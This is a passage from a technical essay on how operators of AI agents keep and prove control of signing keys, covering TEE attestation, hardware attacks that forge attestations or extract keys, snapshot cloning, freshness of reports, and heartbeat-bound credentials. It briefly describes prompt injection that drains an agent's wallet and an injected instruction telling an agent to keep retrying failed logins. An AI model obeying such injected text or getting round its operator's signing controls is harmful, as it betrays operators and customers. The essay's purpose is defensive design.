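- the rules that a request must satisfy before the key signs;
- who approves releases, and what device shows them what they are approving;
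- who can change any of these arrangements.

The firm might state, for example, that its HSM accepts requests only from the build server, that one of two named engineers must approve each release, and that the engineers review the list of changed files on a separate laptop. A customer could then work out that an attacker who took over the build server could request a signature but not approve one, and that the planted file would get through only if an engineer overlooked it in the list.

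Such a statement is hard to prove. The HSM's September record shows that the key may be used only for signing, but not which releases it may sign. If the rules are in ordinary software next to the HSM, the customer has to trust the firm's account of them. An operator can provide stronger evidence by putting the rules and the key in the same TEE, which can attest to the program it is running, including the rules.

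Turnkey's *Why the AI transformation in finance needs governance at the signing layer* argues for enforcing rules where the key signs, a service Turnkey sells. It cites a 2026 attack in which someone took about $200,000 from an agent's wallet by sending a crafted message, without stealing the key. The case is weak evidence because Turnkey doesn't identify the wallet. The argument doesn't depend on the case, though, because a rule in the agent's instructions is text, and other text can cause the agent to ignore it.

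The customer also has to ask who can turn off the rules. If the firm can do so temporarily, an attestation from the morning is of little use by evening, because the rules may have been off in between. A firm that can't turn them off has encumbered its own key, as it would by accepting an investor's veto.

A serious objection to widening custody in this way is that no device could attest to it and no auditor could finish checking it. Whether a signature reflects the operator's wishes depends on how well the model resists injected text, how attentive the approvers are, how secure the build tools are, and even whether employees fall for fake job interviews. Custody that included all of this would mean the same thing as agent security. It might be better for a custody statement to cover the location of the key, which a device can at least report, and leave the rest to other assessments.

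But the operator's statement can stop at the point where requests reach the key. Somebody can inspect which accounts may submit requests, what checks those requests go through and who can change the checks. The model's behaviour and staff training are outside that boundary. If Binance's preliminary account is right, a useful statement would have had to disclose that somebody with a deployment credential could run a program able to get withdrawals signed, but it could have left out job interviews.

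Bybit is a harder case for this reply because its rule required several approvals and the attackers obtained them all. A statement that listed only the rule would have reassured a customer. If it had also described what the approvers saw, the customer could have learned that every approver depended on a web page Bybit did not control.

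## Agents on machines the operator does not own

The firm in the example moved its agent to a rented cloud in May, which gave the provider's staff control of the machine it ran on. On an ordinary server, they could copy a signing key from memory. A TEE is designed to prevent this, and the firm can withhold its key until the rented machine produces evidence that it is running the right program in a genuine TEE.

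Cloud TEEs increasingly protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, called an enclave.

### Sending a key to an attested program

Novak and Birkholz (2026), in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*, describe one form of attested key release in a draft for the IETF. The operator prepares the key before the agent starts:

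1. The operator chooses the agent's identity and works out what a verifier should report about a healthy copy of the agent.
2. A key store, such as an HSM, generates the signing key and a wrapping key. It will give the wrapping key only to a program whose attestation result matches the operator's description, and nobody may change this policy later.
3. The key store encrypts the signing key under the wrapping key and gives the operator the encrypted file, which the operator passes to the agent.

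The rest happens when the agent starts on the rented machine:

4. Inside the TEE, the agent's program generates a temporary key pair, the delivery key. The TEE produces evidence containing the public half, along with a measurement, which is essentially a hash of the program.
5. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, which also contains the public delivery key.
6. The key store compares the result with its policy. If they match, it encrypts the wrapping key so that only the holder of the delivery key can read it.
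7. The program decrypts the wrapping key and uses it to open the signing key.

The operator never sees the unencrypted signing key. The draft treats the encrypted file as safe to disclose because it is useless without the wrapping key. However, the key store keeps its own copy of the signing key so that the operator can renew the agent's certificate without changing keys. Exclusive control therefore depends on the key store as well as the TEE.

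Some practical problems are still open. A measurement can change when the cloud provider updates its firmware, and the draft calls for verifiers to tolerate harmless changes but does not specify how. A program might also present an old result from when the verifier was faulty, so the key store should check the result's timestamp or query the verifier directly.

Novak and Birkholz wrote the draft for replicas, large numbers of identical and often short-lived programs that share one signing key. If one replica leaks the key, all of them are compromised, and the operator has to revoke and replace the credential. They suggest giving separate keys to separate groups of replicas. The draft does not cover long-lived programs that generate their own keys, although a release agent that runs for months is closer to that kind of program. Such an agent could generate its key inside the TEE so that no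 key has to be delivered, but its customers would then have to accept a new public key each time it moved.

### Keeping the key at home

The firm could also leave the key in an HSM on its own premises and have the agent request each signature over the network. Attestation is still useful because the service in front of the HSM can require fresh evidence from the rented machine before it accepts a request.

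| | Key released to the rented machine | Key kept at home |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets by fooling the key service | The key, permanently | Signatures, until the firm cuts off access |
| The firm's record of what the key signed | Whatever the agent reports | Complete, if every request goes through the service |
| A second copy of the agent | Has a working key of its own | Has to ask the same service |
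| The connection to the firm fails | The agent keeps signing | The agent cannot sign |
| What an HSM can attest about the key | That it generated the key, but not that the key was never extractable | That the key was never extractable |

For an agent that signs one release a week, keeping the key on the firm's own machines is clearly better, because a short network delay hardly matters. An agent that makes thousands of payments an hour, or has to work while the firm is unreachable, has a stronger reason to hold a key on the machine where it runs. Even then, the firm could give the agent a short-lived key with a low spending limit and keep the valuable key on its own machines.

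Evidence about the agent's program still matters when the operator keeps the signing key on their own machine. If the host can alter the program without the signing service detecting it, the host can obtain a signature on a bad release.

### Forged evidence

A TEE encrypts a program's memory to protect it from the machine's owner. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel changed how SGX does this when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB for servers. The newer encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The newer design also no longer protects against an attacker replacing current data with old data.

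In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit such weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | They extracted an attestation key from a machine with fully trusted status |
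| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | They gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | They forged Intel attestations and took signing keys out of an AMD confidential VM |

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made these attacks easy to dismiss as laboratory exercises. With the key they extracted, the researchers could sign attestations for programs that ran without any TEE. They also presented an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. The AMD result matters most directly for custody because they extracted signing keys that OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, was using.

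If the firm's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports the right measurement, an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key, and sign a false report that the server is running the firm's agent. The signature will be valid and the measurement will match, so the key service will send the wrapping key. Guards at the firm's cloud provider would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need access to the machine the firm rents.

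The vendors do not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was not designed to withstand attackers with physical access, and that relying parties should understand how well the platforms they trust are guarded. It also pointed to a stronger integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which offers some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). In its own statement, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also put physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and planned no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update.

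The stronger integrity mode is only a partial defense. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a board with $159 of parts to make a server's memory silently discard new data. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as current. In TDX's default mode, they could switch a victim's confidential VM into debug mode and read its memory. That attack fails in the stronger mode, but they could still start their own malicious VM and give it the measurement of a legitimate program. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the board. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, that no simple software patch is possible, and that both vendors again consider the attack out of scope.

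Other attacks on AMD's processors don't require physical access. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, works through the boot firmware, which a cloud provider controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it succeeded every time and let the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the flaw, and its advisory lists firmware updates for affected generations. A later attack, *Mior* (2026), also redirects traffic inside the processor and lets a malicious host forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November together with *SKYFALL*, which lets the host's software recover data from confidential VMs through traces left in the processor's cache.

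A host can also steal a signing key without forging anything. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center used StackWarp to induce a faulty signature inside a confidential VM and recovered an RSA private key from that single signature. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and issued updates for most of the affected processors in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

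The firm can respond to the software attacks by releasing keys only to machines with patched firmware. This works as long as a machine can't misreport its version. AMD's chips derive the key that signs their reports from a secret root seed and the firmware version, so a verifier can tell a patched machine from an unpatched one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor introduced in 2021. Whoever has the seed can presumably compute the keys for patched versions too. A firmware update would then not restore trust in that chip, and the firm would have to exclude it individually.

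### Genuine evidence about the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to use genuine evidence from an uncompromised machine instead of forging it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual protocol for encrypted connections. In a diversion attack, the client checks evidence from a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

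Novak and Birkholz's design puts the delivery key inside the evidence, so that only the program that generated the key should be able to open the reply. This is meant to stop an attacker from relaying messages. But the evidence describes only software, and the same software can run in a guarded data centre or on a server in the attacker's possession.

The cloud providers differ in how much they add. A 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, compares the three largest. Its author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

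- Google Cloud provides Intel's standard evidence for a confidential VM, without a Google signature that ties the processor to a Google building. The author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get evidence that looks the same. A separate Google service, limited to containers, does issue signed tokens.
- Microsoft Azure adds a certificate showing that the VM is in Azure. However, Intel's evidence then describes a layer of Microsoft software, and Microsoft's layer reports on the customer's program.
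- Amazon's Nitro produces a single document signed by Amazon, which is easy to check. It has no memory encryption, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

Google was reportedly working on a way to tie evidence to its own machines when the author wrote.

Several projects try to provide the missing statement about who holds a machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a hosting company sign the identifier of each processor it controls. Resetting a processor to its factory state changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements. The forum post's author said that the tools had not yet shipped and that AMD had announced no equivalent, but by September 2026 Intel had a public code repository for its scheme. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) proposes endorsements by organisations that would work across different makes of TEE. Flashbots' *Mind the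 Gap* presents a protocol that combines two roots of trust, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from the data centre's operator. Proof of Cloud, an alliance supported by several blockchain projects, sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. Its public register could not yet be searched when the forum post was written.

The firm could apply the same idea without any of these schemes by having its key service release keys only to individually listed processors. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists as the stricter option. An attacker who forged evidence on their own server would then get no key unless they also had an attestation key from a listed processor. However, the firm would have to update the list whenever its provider moved the agent.

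One reader of the forum post objected that all this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The objection is largely right. The post's author replied that physical custody is what those companies can provide today, and an endorsement does help the firm by ruling out a machine in someone's garage. But it offers little protection against the provider itself. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The forum post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that removing the host from the set of trusted parties is a bad idea. In her view, the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

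The custody statement "the key is in a TEE" is incomplete without the name of whoever holds the machine. A relying party would also want to know whether the key service accepts any genuine processor or only listed ones.

### Two agents from one snapshot

Cloud providers routinely take snapshots of virtual machines, restore those snapshots after a failure and move running machines to other hardware. Any of these can leave two copies of an agent, or one copy that has lost its recent memory. Suppose the firm gives its agent a budget of $1,000 a day for cloud services. If the host restores the morning's snapshot in the evening, the agent can spend another $1,000. If two copies run at once, each may spend $1,000 while its own records look correct. Both copies run the right program, so an attestation of either one would be true.

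*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for SGX. The hardware stops a host from copying an enclave's live memory, but not from starting the same program twice on one machine. An enclave encrypts the secrets it stores on disk with a key that depends only on the machine and the program, so both copies can decrypt them. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no way to tell the copies apart.

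In a survey of 72 SGX applications, 14 were vulnerable to duplication, including a key management service. Eleven had no protection against duplication or restored state. The other three used a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that only goes up. A program can store the counter's value with its data and reject any data with an old value.

A counter doesn't prevent duplication, as Briongos and colleagues showed by attacking BI-SGX, a system for analysing private data. They started two copies and let each increase the counter before either read it. Both copies then read the same number and attached it to different data, so the system would accept either version as genuine.

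Their remedy, CloneBuster, lets an enclave detect its own copies through the processor's cache, the small fast memory that all programs on the machine share. The cache consists of sets, each with room for a fixed number $W$ of data blocks. An enclave fills $m$ places in certain sets with its own data, then repeatedly measures how long that data takes to read. If the reads become slow, something has pushed the data out. Copies of the same program always use the same sets, so two copies are certain to disturb each other if

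$$2m > W$$

On the test machine $W$ was 16, and Briongos and colleagues chose $m = 12$, so two copies would need 24 places when only 16 exist. A smaller $m$ can allow a planned number of copies, $N$, and still reveal one more if $W/(N+1) < m \le W/N$.

The operating system, which may be hostile, decides where an enclave's memory goes and could try to assign two copies to different cache sets. It controls four of the relevant address bits, so CloneBuster monitors all 16 possibilities.

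CloneBuster detected copies very accurately in tests. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which combines missed copies and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. With the longest observation period, CloneBuster scored 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 while a video encoder was using the cache heavily. When it guarded BI-SGX, it missed 0.04% of attacks and raised false alarms 0.15% of the time. It slowed programs by 4 to 5%. A medium-length check took less than a hundredth of the time needed for one RSA signature, so an agent could easily run one before each signature. Running it continuously for months would be a mistake, because each check takes a fraction of a millisecond, and with so many checks even a tiny error rate would soon produce false alarms.

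CloneBuster detects copies of an enclave only when they run on the same machine at the same time. Briongos and colleagues designed it against an attacker who has taken over the operating system, and they assume that the cloud provider tells the truth about its processors. The version they tested does not handle a host that slows down the enclave's timer, and they are unsure whether it catches every pattern of interruptions. CloneBuster also does not cover confidential VMs.

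Attested key release can make duplication worse. In Novak and Birkholz's design, any program that matches the policy may have the signing key, and the key store is meant to serve many identical replicas. It therefore has no basis for refusing an extra replica started by the host. The draft also permits a program to save its key on disk, encrypted under a key tied to the machine, so that it can restart without contacting a verifier. An extra copy on that machine could then obtain the key without the firm's knowledge.

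If the signing key stays on the operator's own hardware, the operator's signing service can allow only one active copy of the agent. When a restored copy registers, the service stops answering requests from the previous one. The service also keeps the spending total, so the host can't reset the budget by restoring an earlier copy, though it can still choose which copy stays active.

### What a restored agent can find out

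Suppose the firm discovers the August theft and revokes the January key on 1 September. A week later, somebody restores the agent from its May snapshot on an unfamiliar machine. The agent still has a signing key in memory and receives a request to sign a release. Before signing, it tries to determine whether its operator still controls the key.

An agent on an ordinary machine can't tell whether a message was signed with its operator's key. The host can replace the operator's public key in the agent's memory with a thief's, or change the checking program so that it accepts every signature. If the agent is built around a language model, the model normally leaves the arithmetic of a signature check to the agent runtime, so a hostile runtime can also falsely report that a signature is valid.

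An agent is better off when a working TEE covers both its runtime and the check, but the host still controls most of what reaches the agent from outside.

| What the agent consults | What a hostile host can do | What a working TEE changes |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Set the date to May, or pause the agent for a month | Little, unless the processor has a counter that the host cannot alter |
| The network | Block, delay or repeat messages | The host cannot forge a message that the operator has signed |
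| Its own memory | Change its records and the keys it trusts | The host cannot edit them, but may restore an older version |
| A revocation list | Supply the list from May, with a valid signature | Nothing, because the old list is genuine |

In this case the date, the agent's memories and the revocation list would all be four months behind, so comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the problem.

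A fresh challenge is better. The agent picks a nonce $n$ and asks the firm to sign it with its long-term key, together with the date $T$ and the current status of the January key:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{firm}},\; n \,\|\, T \,\|\, \text{status})$$

The host can't answer this with anything recorded in May. If the firm answers, the agent learns that it is now September and that the January key is revoked. If the host blocks the message, the agent gets no answer and should refuse to sign. A hostile host can stop the agent from working this way, but it could already do that by switching off the machine.

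The challenge must go to the long-term key, which the firm kept somewhere else, because the thief could also answer for the January key.

The nonce must also be new. Someone who takes a snapshot just after the agent has chosen $n$ and then records the firm's answer can later restore the snapshot and replay the answer, which the agent would accept as fresh. The agent's program should therefore draw a new nonce from the processor's hardware after every restart and discard any challenge that was open when the machine stopped. This still fails if the program cannot tell that it has been restored from a snapshot.

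An honest answer dated 8 September shows only that the current date is 8 September or later. The host may have held the message back for weeks, or may pause the agent for weeks between the check and the signature. How often to repeat the challenge is a matter for regular attestation over time.

The agent can't settle some questions even with a perfect TEE and a fresh answer. If a thief has secretly copied the long-term key as well, the thief's answers will be indistinguishable from the firm's. The agent also can't tell whether the person operating the firm's key is acting under threat, or whether another copy of itself on another machine has just received the same assurance. It can't establish from the inside that its TEE is genuine, either. It can request evidence and check the manufacturer's signature, but a host that has broken the TEE can falsify the result of that check.

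The firm can judge the new machine better than the agent can, because it can examine the machine's evidence from outside, compare the processor with its list and check whether another copy of the agent is already active. If the firm keeps the key on its own systems, its signing service can refuse a request from an agent that has been deceived.

It also matters how an agent behaves when it doubts who is in charge. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses an extreme case in its January 2026 text. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, for instance by stealing its weights, it should openly withdraw its help and become passive. It should still not deceive anyone, sabotage anything or try to escape. For a release agent, that would mean declining to sign and explaining why, without moving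 the key somewhere it considers safer.

An unfamiliar machine is not strong evidence of theft, because the firm's own recovery from a hardware failure would look much the same to the agent: a new host, a gap in its memory and a wrong clock. If the firm wants its agent to be cautious about signing after a restart, someone there must be ready to answer the challenge whenever the firm restores a backup.

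## Repeating the attestation over time

A fresh answer from the firm covers one moment, such as 10:00 on Monday. Customers who rely on an agent for months usually want a claim that the firm alone controlled the key for a whole period, such as a month, including the times when nobody was checking.

Oddly, if a report could establish exclusive control directly, one report at the end of the month would be enough to rule out a copied key. A thief who copies the key on 10 August normally still has the copy on 31 August, so proof that no copy existed on the 31st would cover the earlier days too. No such proof exists for an ordinary key. What a report can establish is the state of the equipment, such as which program is running or whether the device would export the key. That state can go wrong for a minute and then recover, but a copy made in that minute lasts. Writing $S(t)$ for "the equipment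 was in a good state at time $t$", a series of good reports gives

$$S(t_1),\ S(t_2),\ \ldots,\ S(t_n)$$

and the monthly claim needs $S(t)$ for every $t$ in between.

### Gaps between reports

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies the gap between attestations in small embedded devices, such as sensors that measure energy use. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) Malware can alter a sensor's program, falsify its readings and restore the original program just before the next report. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't help, because the malware can see the request for a report arrive.

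In principle, the device could report so often that no malware fits between two reports. In their example, measuring 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, and the fastest malware needs one million cycles to arrive, do its work and leave. The gaps must then be shorter than a million cycles, which leaves useful work with a share of less than

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3.6} \approx 22\%$$

of the processor's time. The device would spend almost 80% of its time measuring itself, and faster malware would raise that share. Copying a short key file is about as quick as a malicious act can be.

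Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that watches for changes to program memory and records the time of the latest one where no software can alter it. The device includes this time, $t_{LMT}$, in its signed report. To check the period since $t_0$, a verifier accepts the report only if $t_{LMT} < t_0$, so one report covers the whole period. In a version for devices without a clock, the device instead saves the first challenge it receives from the verifier after a change and keeps it until the program changes again. If a September report still contains May's challenge, the program has not changed since the device received that challenge.

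RATA is for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, and it ignores changes to data, so the firm couldn't use it for a release agent. On larger devices, a report still covers the gap between attestations only if it includes history that the device recorded itself.

A TPM keeps a little of this history. It counts its resets and restarts since it was last cleared, and records how long it has been powered on since then, according to the Arch Linux manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)*. The *tpm2_gettime(1)* page describes how to get these values in signed form. If the counts are the same on 1 and 31 August, nobody rebooted the machine into other software, copied the key and then rebooted into the approved software. Clearing the TPM sets the counts back to zero, so the verifier should also check that the clock has advanced by 30 days.

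The table assumes that each device works as designed.

| Item in the report | Can it change and change back unseen? | What the same value on 1 and 31 August shows about the days between |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that may request signatures | Yes | Nothing |
| Firmware version | Yes, if the device permits downgrades | Nothing, unless the device blocks downgrades |
| "Extractable: false" | No, because the setting can change only to false | The HSM would not have exported the key |
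| "Never-extractable: true" | No | The same, and also for every day before August |
| TPM reset and restart counts | Only if somebody clears the chip | The machine did not reboot |

None of these values would reveal an intruder who broke into the running system and used the firm's own access to the key.

A device that is often offline can measure itself on a schedule and hand over the results later, as in *ERASMUS* (2017). This requires a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware present during a scheduled measurement can delete the result, set the clock back and leave. The clean device then takes a good measurement for the same time, and the malware returns and corrects the clock.

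### Dating a report

A series of reports doesn't show that an operator still controls the keys if somebody prepared them all in advance or keeps resending an old one. RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish freshness, which give different guarantees about the order of events.

With a nonce, the verifier learns that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce and before the answer arrived. The device needs no clock. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that values inside the report may be much older than the signature, because a device can save a value at start-up and sign it weeks later. If the device also reports how old the value was at signing, and the verifier believes it, then

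$$\text{age on arrival} \le (t_{\text{received}} - t_{\text{nonce sent}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{measured}})$$

If the device timestamps the attestation report itself, the verifier has to trust the device's clock, and many TEEs have access only to a clock that the host can set wrongly. A separate time-stamping service can instead sign a hash of the report together with the date. This shows that the report existed by that date, but the operator could have made it long before.

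A device can use a public random value to show that its report was made after a certain time. A service publishes an unpredictable number at intervals, and the device includes the latest one in its report. The report could still have been made long after the number was published.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft IETF standard for such shared values, timestamps and counters. Any number of devices and verifiers can use the same marker, which suits a firm with thousands of customers better than answering thousands of nonces. However, if a marker stays acceptable for an hour, an operator can produce a good report at the start, change the equipment and send the report at the end. If it stays acceptable for only a few seconds, verifiers will reject accurate reports from distant devices. The service that issues markers also becomes a target, since anyone with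 its signing key can make old reports look current or issue markers for the future.

The firm can combine two of these methods to date a statement for all its customers at once. It could include the public value from noon on 1 September and have a time-stamping service sign the result at 12:05. A customer who reads the statement in October can then verify that somebody made it within those five minutes.

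A new nonce shows that a report is fresh only if the verifier compares it with the nonce in the signed report. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, examined an open-source verifier that serves as a reference for others. For two kinds of TPM evidence, Veraison never made this comparison, although it chose a new nonce for each session and repeated it in its result, which made it look as if it had checked. Sokolov replayed an old report from an emulated TPM, and it passed. He confirmed the problem for the second kind of evidence only by reading the code. With a one-line patch and a rule comparing the two nonces, Veraison accepted the report in its own session and rejected it in a later one. A contributor's fix in July made the signed nonce available for comparison but did not include the rule.

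With the faulty check, an operator could have passed every monthly inspection with one good report from January.

### Statements signed with the key they vouch for

Suppose the firm publishes a statement on the first of every month, signed with its release key, that it still has sole control of that key. If the key has been stolen and the firm hasn't noticed, it will sign the 1 September statement in good faith. If it discovers the theft later that month and stops publishing, the thief can sign October's statement, and customers will see an unbroken series.

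If the firm signs the statements with a second key that the thief doesn't have, the thief can't continue the series, and the firm can end it by no longer signing. But the firm would still have issued the September statement, because it believed the statement was true. A second key lets the firm warn customers about a theft it knows of, but doesn't help the firm detect one.

An HSM's attestation key can strengthen the evidence because the HSM fills in the record itself, without relying on anyone at the firm to notice a theft. A second channel, such as a notice on a website run by different staff, works much like a second key held by people. The second key or channel has to be out of the thief's reach. For example, keeping both keys in the same nightly backup would let a thief take them together.

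### How heartbeats cut off an agent

A heartbeat is a short signed message sent at a fixed interval, and the sender is no longer trusted if the messages stop. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses heartbeats to stop groups of agents. A parent agent creates keys for its child agents, and a child can log in to a service only while the parent keeps sending heartbeats. When the operator shuts down the parent, the children lose access even if nobody can reach them.

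The parent has an identity key $sk_p$. From this it derives a heartbeat key $hsk_p$, with public half $hpk_p$, and a secret $cdk_p$ for creating children's keys. For a child named $id_c$, it computes the child's key and a hash that ties the child to this parent:

$$sk_c = \mathrm{Derive}(cdk_p, id_c), \qquad b_c = H(hpk_p \,\|\, id_c)$$

The child's credential contains $b_c$ and the child's public key. A child can't derive the parent's key from its own. But anyone with the parent's identity key can compute the heartbeat key and all the children's keys, so a separate heartbeat key gives no protection if the identity key leaks.

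Time is divided into intervals of length $\Delta$, numbered $e = \lfloor t/\Delta \rfloor$. In each interval the parent signs the current number:

$$\sigma_h = \mathrm{Sign}(hsk_p,\ H(hpk_p \,\|\, e))$$

To log in, the child receives a nonce $c$ from the service and signs it together with the latest heartbeat:

$$\sigma_c = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_c,\ c \,\|\, e \,\|\, \sigma_h)$$

The service needs only a stored copy of $hpk_p$ and its own clock to make four checks:

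1. The heartbeat is no older than the freshness limit $W$.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The hash $b_c$ matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's signature over the nonce and the heartbeat is valid.

The service must also reject heartbeats numbered for the future. The published algorithm omits this check, although the tested program made it.

Deochake suggests that a parent can cut off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. This looks weak against theft, because every child receives the same heartbeat. A thief with one child's key could get the heartbeat from any of the others, so the firm would probably have to stop the whole group.

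The maximum delay follows from the first check. Suppose the parent stops at time $t_r$, after sending heartbeat number $e_r = \lfloor t_r/\Delta \rfloor$. The service accepts that heartbeat as long as its clock shows an interval number of at most $e_r + W/\Delta$, so acceptance ends at

$$\left(e_r + \frac{W}{\Delta} + 1\right)\Delta = e_r\Delta + W + \Delta$$

Since $e_r\Delta \le t_r$, this is at most $W + \Delta$ after the parent stopped. If the service's clock is slow by up to $\varepsilon$, acceptance can last that much longer:

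$$\text{window} \le W + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

With a 10-second interval, a 30-second limit and accurate clocks, the service can keep accepting the last heartbeat for up to 40 seconds after the parent stops. If the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops immediately, the service accepts it until 12:00:40. If the parent stops at 12:00:09 instead, acceptance still ends at 12:00:40, 31 seconds later. A service whose clock is one second slow could accept the heartbeat for up to 41 seconds.

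### What the heartbeat tests showed

Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds in this configuration. With a 2-second interval, the window was 7.8 seconds, against a limit of 8 seconds. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest level lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over its 8-second limit, though Deochake counts this as a pass. A complete login took 0.26 milliseconds of computation, and the time per check stayed the same from 10 agents to 10,000.

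Deochake also ran five agents built on GPT-4o-mini and killed the program directing them. With ordinary access tokens, which last an hour, the agents made 175 more tool calls during the 45-second test. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. When injected text told an agent to ignore login errors, it kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed. The headline figure of a 90-fold improvement comes from comparing 40 seconds with the tokens' one-hour lifetime. Compared with certificates that last five minutes, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

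In the test closest to the August theft, an attacker had a child's key and a recent heartbeat. The child and the attacker could both log in while the parent was running, and the heartbeats did not reveal that the key had been copied. Because access depended on the heartbeats, both lost it 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

Deochake acknowledges that the offline guarantee fails if a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key. The thief can then produce heartbeats indefinitely, and services have to learn over the network that the key is no longer valid. The design assumes that secure hardware prevents copying, so it moves the custody problem from the agent's key to the parent's key, which the firm can at least keep on its own premises.

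Someone who can get signatures from the parent's key for a few minutes could sign heartbeats for the coming year, because a heartbeat contains nothing unpredictable. At the speed Deochake measured in software, signing a year's supply would take less than three minutes. Adding a public random value to each heartbeat would prevent this, but services would then need a network connection to learn the value, and the design's main advantage is that they don't need one.

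### Keys that work only while conditions hold

Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) want to avoid both repeated messages and frequent key changes. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, a July draft for the IETF from the security company WinMagic, they argue that operators rotate agents' keys often because a thief can copy a software key, and rotation limits how long the copy is useful. Hardware that prevents copying removes that reason for frequent rotation.

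In one design, a TPM, TEE or similar hardware stores the key and allows its use only while certain conditions hold, such as the machine running approved software. If a condition fails, the hardware blocks the next signature. The credential needs no expiry date or revocation message, because after a failure the machine can no longer prove possession of the key.

A rule that lets the hardware sign only under set conditions deals with gaps better than periodic reports do. The conditions apply whenever the key signs, so a lapse between reports matters less if nobody could use or copy the key during it. Once the customer has good evidence of the rule, each signature is evidence that the conditions held when the hardware made it. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues concede that without such evidence, the condition is only an assertion.

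They list several other limits:

- A connection that is already open stays open, because it doesn't use the key again.
- Software observes some of the conditions, and an attacker deep enough in the system might deceive it.
- A snapshot of a virtual machine can include its virtual TPM and the key inside, so the design has to tie the key to one instance and prevent anyone from restoring an older state.
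- If the operator withdraws an agent's permission while the machine is still healthy, no local condition fails, and the operator has to send a separate signal.

The last limit matters in the test case. If a customer reports a suspicious release, nothing on the machine has changed, so the key keeps working until the firm intervenes. A heartbeat would let the firm withdraw trust from outside the machine, so the two designs complement each other.

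The argument about rotation is sound for theft by copying, but there are other reasons to replace a key. A hardware flaw might let someone extract the key, or someone might compute it from the public key. An operator planning a run of several years should not keep one key throughout just because it is non-exportable.

### How often the firm should report

Suppose the firm sends signed reports from a separate device, and customers accept reports up to three intervals old. The table assumes that 1% of reports go missing at random for harmless reasons, that an intruder doesn't know when reports are due, and that each message is 168 bytes, like Deochake's heartbeats.

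| | Daily | Hourly | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in 30 days | 30 | 720 | 259,200 |
| Chance that a report falls within a one-minute lapse | 0.07% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Chance that a report falls within a one-second lapse | 0.001% | 0.03% | 10% |
| Longest acceptance after the firm stops | 4 days | 4 hours | 40 seconds |
| False alarms a month, if one missing report is enough | 0.3 | 7 | 2,592 |
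| False alarms a month, if it takes four in a row | Almost none | Almost none | 0.003 |
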